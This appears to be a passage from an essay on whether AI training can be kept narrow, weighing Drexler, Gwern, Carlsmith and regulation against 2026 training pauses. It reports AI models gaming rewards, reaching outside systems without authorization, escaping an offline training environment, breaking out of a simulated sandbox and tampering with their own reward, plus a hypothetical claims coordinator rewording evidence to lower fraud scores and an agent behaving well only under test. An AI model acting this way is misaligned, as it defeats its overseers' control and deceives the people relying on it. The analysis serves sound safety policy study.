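Suppose a car insurer processes claims with five narrow services. One extracts the facts from a customer's claim form, and another checks whether the policy covers the damage. A third estimates the repair bill from photographs, a fourth estimates the risk of fraud, and a fifth drafts a letter and a payment order. The insurer can test each service on thousands of past claims.

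If each of the insurer's five services is right 98 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right on only about 90 percent of claims. Improving each service to 99.5 percent raises that share to about 97.5 percent. The insurer therefore needs checks between the steps as well as accurate services.

Something also has to decide what happens next. Suppose a flood has swept a customer's car away, so there are no photographs of the damage. The outcome depends on who or what coordinates the services:

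| Coordinator | Response to the missing photographs | Where the flexible control is |
|---|---|---|
| A claims handler | phones the customer and accepts other evidence | in the person |
| Fixed software | stops and puts the claim in a queue for staff | in the staff who handle the exceptions |
| A general AI model | asks for a police report and treats the car as a total loss | in the model |

When a claims handler is in charge, the services work like tools. Fixed software instead follows rules a programmer wrote in advance, such as paying a claim automatically if the policy covers the damage, the estimate is below \$1,000 and the fraud risk is low. This may save more labour on routine claims, but people have to deal with everything the programmer didn't anticipate.

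The general model could handle many of the unusual claims too. That takes flexible goal-directed control, and the model could also learn the wrong goal. If the insurer rewards it for settling claims quickly, it might start rewriting damage descriptions to be vaguer because vaguer ones receive lower fraud scores. The assembly would then be pursuing a goal that nobody intended, even though none of the five services had changed.

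### Whether the assembly is an agent

Drexler gives several reasons why a group of advanced AI systems, each with a limited job, need not behave like a single agent, although some people who work on AI safety have assumed it would. Interacting rational agents don't necessarily maximize any common quantity, and they can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Systems can compete for the same job or criticize each other's work. A client can consult one system and then its competitor, which would be impossible if they were one agent. A system that always gives the same output for the same input also can't bargain with another system or adapt its behaviour to help it.

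The insurance example mostly supports Drexler when a person or fixed software is in charge. The fraud service and the repair estimator have no common plan, and connecting them with a flowchart doesn't give them one. But his argument shows only that a collection of services need not be an agent. He accepts that services could be combined into something equivalent to a general agent and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He even expects a complete collection to include a service that coordinates the others and gives users a single, seamless way to reach them all.

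Separate services can still limit what a coordinating model does. The insurer could send the customer's original documents directly to the fraud service, so the coordinator cannot reword them. It could also cap the payments the coordinator can approve and have another service check a sample of settled claims. These measures would prevent some harm without making the coordinator less flexible.

Fixed software can also drift towards a goal if the insurer keeps adjusting it automatically. Suppose another program changes the payment rules every week and keeps whichever changes increase profit. The rules might come to reject claims from customers who rarely appeal, although no part of the system planned this. Drexler recognizes a similar danger, observing that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He says the conditions for avoiding unintended agent-like behaviour need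 further study.

Robbins considers a related case, the driverless car, which contains many algorithms with small, well-defined jobs. An algorithm that only counts passengers, for example, would be easy to envelop. Robbins argues that each part should satisfy his rule, but that people must also evaluate the car as a whole, because its turning and braking are what affect them. By the same reasoning, an insurer that has tested five services separately still knows little about what a general coordinator will do with them.

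### What specialization leaves out

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines whether AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity. He discusses controlling a system's capabilities, objectives, and circumstances as ways to help prevent this. In these terms, narrow training limits a system's capabilities, and enveloping limits its circumstances.

The systems that concern him have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also understand reasonably accurately what they could do by gaining and keeping power over people.

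The first property requires excellence at only some powerful tasks, so a specialist can have all three properties. A system that was excellent at persuasion and poor at everything else could be dangerous if it made plans and understood power. By this definition, specialization reduces the danger only if it keeps a system away from powerful tasks or prevents it from planning or understanding power.

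The five insurance services appear to have none of these properties. A general model that coordinates them would certainly plan, and it would probably have learned a good deal in pretraining about how people gain power. Its work on car insurance would give it little opportunity to use that knowledge, but this protection could disappear if the insurer gave it wider access.

### Work that suits narrow systems

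Narrow systems are best suited to work that is repeated often, easy to check and slow to change. Repetition provides training data and spreads the expense of building a special setting over many cases. Easy checking lets people catch mistakes before they accumulate, and slow change keeps old test results relevant. Moving shelves around a warehouse meets all three conditions, as does much routine claims handling. Translating product manuals does too, if someone who knows both languages checks a sample.

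Some jobs are only partly suited to narrow systems. Fraud detection is repetitive, but fraudsters change their methods. Choosing a medical treatment may be routine, yet the doctor might not learn for years whether it was the right choice. Narrow systems can still help with such work if people update them often or treat their outputs as advice.

Narrow systems are least suited to work that mostly involves deciding what to do next, such as running StoreBench's simulated clothing store, where suppliers fail and market shocks arrive without warning, or responding to a new kind of emergency. Drexler would divide complicated work into smaller tasks. In engineering, for instance, separate services could propose designs, simulate them and look for faults. This works well as long as the division of labour still suits the work. If the simulations show that the whole approach is wrong, someone has to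 decide what the new tasks are.

If a person makes that decision, narrow services can still save a great deal of labour on the individual tasks while the person keeps flexible control. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for organizations willing to keep people in that role. Floridi, Robbins and Drexler argue mainly from examples, which don't show how much valuable work could be organized this way. Replacing the human coordinator with an agent would save the most labour in the jobs that suit narrow systems least.

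## Competitive pressure toward open-ended training

An organization that keeps a person in charge of its narrow AI services forgoes the labour savings an agent would bring. For premise 6 to hold, developers and their customers would have to keep forgoing these savings even if their rivals did not. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern compares tools, which only supply information for people to act on, with agents, which act for themselves, and argues that most developers and customers would switch to agents.

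### Why agents tend to replace tools

Gwern's economic argument begins with the claim that customers value agents more than tools. People who ask a map program for a route want to reach their destination, and many would happily skip the driving. An agent that finds equally good routes and also drives is worth more to them than a tool that only finds routes.

People also slow a process down. Suppose a machine accounts for a share $q$ of the time a process takes, and the machine becomes $k$ times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

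$$\frac{1}{(1-q)+q/k}.$$

If a machine takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes five minutes to check it, making the machine ten times as fast makes the process only 1.8 times as fast. Even an instantaneous machine would only double the speed of the process. But if the company uses the faster machine and also removes the person, the job takes half a minute instead of ten. The faster the machine gets, the greater the speedup the company gains by dropping the check.

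The check may also stop improving the results. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough time horizon to benefit from exploration. But a company has to compare the systems it can build, and an agent that hasn't learned when not to act may be worse than a tool.

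Gwern's more substantial argument is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that temperature to within about a degree. It needs on the order of 1,000 tests if they are chosen at random, but only about 10 if it can choose each test to halve the remaining range. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games in its data. Gwern extends the idea to systems that choose how long to compute, which examples to train on and what to look up on the internet.

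### What the argument leaves open

Choosing the next training example is a very limited action, and a program could do it well without making plans about the outside world. Language models also acquire most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text that they don't choose. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. A developer might therefore get most of a system's intelligence from prediction and add only a little agency.

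The bigger gap in Gwern's argument, as applied to task restriction, is that a narrow system can be an agent. AlphaGo chooses actions in order to win, but it learned under one set of rules, so it shows that an agent can beat a tool without training in many environments. Gwern's argument counts against premise 6 only if valuable jobs are too varied or changeable for narrow agents, which premise 5 left open. He notes that Drexler expects narrow services to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

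Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, and that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption. Adoption also depends heavily on who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general agent would save an insurer \$2 million a year in wages but bring a 3 percent annual chance of a \$100 million loss. The expected loss is \$3 million a year, so an insurer that bears all of it should keep its staff. If customers would bear \$80 million of the loss, the insurer's own expected loss is only \$0.6 million a year, and it can expect to gain \$1.4 million a year by using the agent.

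Companies cannot always pass such losses on. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Some buyers also value predictability. High-frequency trading is one of Gwern's examples of a business with little room for human checks, yet trading firms limit the size and price of the orders their programs can place. But a general model that operates within strict limits may satisfy these buyers, so liability and caution encourage narrow use more than narrow training.

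### The market for training environments

Laboratories build agents because agents make business sense and users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers now spend heavily on environments to train agents. In September 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the following year. The reported discussion indicates how valuable the company expected the environments to be, though it doesn't prove that the company spent the money.

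A small industry has formed to meet this demand. Mechanize, a startup founded in 2025, specializes in building environments, and the data companies Surge AI and Mercor have started building them too. In August 2025, Prime Intellect opened a public hub where developers can share environments, making them available to people who can't afford to commission their own.

Other developers generate environments automatically. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts to train DeepSeek-V3.2 as an agent. It found that reinforcement learning on generated tasks improved the model on separate tests of tool use, whereas reinforcement learning on only coding and search did not. This finding gives competitors a reason to broaden their own training.

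Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than ever, and faster than its systems could check them for faults.

Academic researchers are pursuing the same goal. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) surveys ways to improve a training loop in which an environment generates tasks, an agent attempts them, and the environment scores the attempts. Researchers make the tasks harder or more varied, adjust their difficulty as the agent improves, make the environment more realistic, and provide more frequent or reliable feedback.

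Only some of these improvements conflict with task restriction. A developer could give a claims-handling system more realistic documents and better feedback without adding any new kind of work. But Huang and colleagues also call for more diverse environments, to stop agents from overfitting to particular patterns of action. They acknowledge that adding different environments brings diminishing returns, and suggest that future systems should adapt their way of learning to each environment, which would take training even further from fixed responses.

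Diminishing returns may eventually limit how many environments developers use, but a company will keep adding them as long as each one is worth more than it costs. With automatic generation, a company could end up using thousands of environments.

### The case for open-ended training

Some researchers want agents to learn from an endless supply of tasks or experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that training on human data is approaching its limits, because developers have used up much of the best data and people cannot supply knowledge they don't yet have. They expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years.

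"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. The checker applies the same rules to every proof, so AlphaProof is better evidence for the value of experience than of diverse environments.

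Silver and Sutton also see safety benefits in continued learning. An agent could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, while a fixed system would carry on. This directly challenges premise 4, because it treats adaptability as a protection. But they admit that agents acting on their own over long periods would give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. The observer sees everything a system produces up to time $t$, then tries to predict what it will produce at a later time $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the expected error. The system's output is novel if there is always a later time $T'$ when it will be harder to predict:

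$$\ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T)\quad\text{for some } T'>T.$$

The output is learnable if seeing more of it improves the prediction:

$$\ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T)\quad\text{for some } t' \text{ between } t \text{ and } T.$$

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are surprising but that an observer can learn from. Television static doesn't qualify because watching more of it doesn't help anyone predict the next frame, and a music box doesn't qualify because it soon stops being surprising. Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended, since it has to keep making discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from. They doubt that training on a fixed dataset can achieve this.

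The definition does not require multiple environments. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although it is narrow, because it kept producing moves that surprised and taught expert players. A developer could therefore pursue open-ended discovery in Go or formal mathematics and still have a system that does only one job. But a limit on the number of environments would not stop such a system from becoming extremely good at planning within its one environment.

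### What the 2026 pauses limited

Developers do sometimes hold back training. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2026, although neither was trying to make its models narrower.

| Date in 2026 | What the company limited | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments | reward hacking, misconfigured environments and accidental training on models' written reasoning | the freeze lasted about a month |
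| After the July incidents | Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | unauthorized access to outside systems during evaluations | most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments stayed paused |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | the Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its forthcoming model Astra | the pause lasted two weeks, and a larger planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
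| 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | a model found a way out of its offline environment | training resumed on 1 October |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models | to let safety and security measures keep up with development | no end date in the announcement's news coverage |

Anthropic's April freeze came before the incidents. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It returned them to the mix after fixing them. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had pointed to their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem with their agents.

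Anthropic also trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating, then tested it in simulated scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment did not compare training in a few environments with training in many.

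Even so, it suggests a different reason to keep environments few, which is that people can inspect them properly. Suppose that 10 percent of environments have a serious flaw and reviewers miss a tenth of the flaws. A developer with 100 environments would train in one flawed environment, while a developer with 1,800 would train in 18. Anthropic reports that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flaws can get past review. But a developer could also solve this problem by hiring more reviewers, without reducing diversity.

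OpenAI's August measures concerned security and monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and a monitoring system that OpenAI estimates adds about 20 percent to the computation used for the inference it monitors. The company says the work added great cost and delay to its research. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept some smaller experimental runs on hold when it restarted its largest run.

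OpenAI has kept one restriction in place after its pauses ended. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026), published in October. *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the company as saying it built a cached version of the web where models can "still learn to browse, search, and use applications." OpenAI had built this offline environment before the September pause, and used the pause to strengthen its containment after a model found a way out.

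Working offline limits the damage a model can do while it trains, but probably has little effect on what it learns to do. Browsing a saved copy of a shop's website calls for much the same behaviour as browsing the live one, so using the copy barely changes the diversity of training, as defined here. Huang and colleagues describe researchers using saved copies of real databases for a different purpose, to make varied training cheaper while keeping it fairly realistic.

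Anthropic's latest pause also differs from task restriction. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Withholding new models from general release reduces the number of people who can use them but does not by itself limit the environments in which Anthropic trains its models.

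These cases show that companies will accept some delay and expense for safety, even in a competitive market. But most of the pauses in training lasted a few weeks, and the companies could expect to resume with their models' abilities intact, whereas task restriction would require them to give up abilities permanently. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as laboratories giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her view, cautioned that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted.

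In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. By August, it was calling for the whole industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. Political support for binding limits is uncertain. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because of its lead over China.

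### What a binding limit would have to measure

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal measure of generality. Its Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new and distinct tasks, its autonomy, and the tools it can use. Other criteria are the model's size, data, computation and number of users. Providers of models judged to pose systemic risk must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but the Act does not limit how broadly they train them.

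The EU AI Act gives developers a small incentive to keep their models narrow. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even if its training used a great deal of computation. Its developer therefore avoids the obligations for general-purpose models.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, propose a stricter rule for a different kind of system: long-term planning agents, which choose plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period. Developers would not be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones, because such an agent might recognize a safety test and behave well until it ended. Regulators would judge which systems were dangerously capable partly by the resources used to build them, such as computation.

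These rules would often disagree with a limit on environment diversity:

| System | Annex XIII | Cohen and colleagues | Limit on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful agent trained to plan years ahead in one environment | probably outside the rules | forbidden | allowed |
| Powerful model trained on a thousand kinds of short task | probably covered | probably allowed | forbidden |

Cohen and colleagues' rule better addresses the danger of learned planning, since an agent can learn to plan over long periods in a single environment. A limit on diversity would better prevent competence from carrying over to new settings. Annex XIII deals with a model's abilities after training, so it cannot stop a developer from producing them.

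Computing power is comparatively easy to measure. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes about $1.2\times10^{25}$ operations, just above the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An inspector can check the developer's figure against how many chips it used, how long they ran and how much electricity they consumed.

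Environments have no such natural unit. A developer limited to one training environment could combine ten simulated shops into a single program with a menu at the start. Reading the code would not settle how many environments there are either, since Zhang and colleagues point out that environments with different code can behave identically from the agent's point of view.

An inspector could instead run test policies in two environments and compare the results using the distance measure that Zhang and colleagues propose. But an inspector can try only some of the possible policies, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the environments are alike. Even a clear difference might not show real diversity, because the measure tends to overstate it. Checking every pair among 1,800 environments would take about 1.6 million comparisons, and a developer that generates new environments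 during training would keep adding more.

Outsiders would also need access to a company's most closely guarded systems, and even invited reviewers face limits. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

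Regulators could test the finished model in held-out environments instead of counting the ones used in training. This would measure the ability that task restriction is meant to prevent, but only after training had produced it. A model with that ability could also score low because it was unfamiliar with the commands or concealed what it could do.

### How restraint can shift training elsewhere

If one laboratory stopped buying environments, the firms that build them would look for other buyers. Prices might fall, making broad training cheaper for the laboratory's rivals. The laboratory's customers who wanted general agents could switch suppliers, and it would lose the revenue that pays for its next round of training. A competitor could also take a narrow model whose weights were public and train it in as many environments as it liked.

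Economists describe a similar problem in climate policy, where strict rules in one country can move polluting factories to another. The shift is usually partial, and the same might be true here. Some rivals would lack the chips or skilled staff to take over all the work, and delaying the most capable laboratory could delay everyone who copies its methods. One company's restraint might therefore reduce total broad training, although by less than the company gave up.

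Developers could limit this shift by agreeing to keep their training narrow only as long as their rivals do. Each would then have to check that the others were complying. Today, they could agree on a limit on computing power far more easily than a limit on the diversity of environments.
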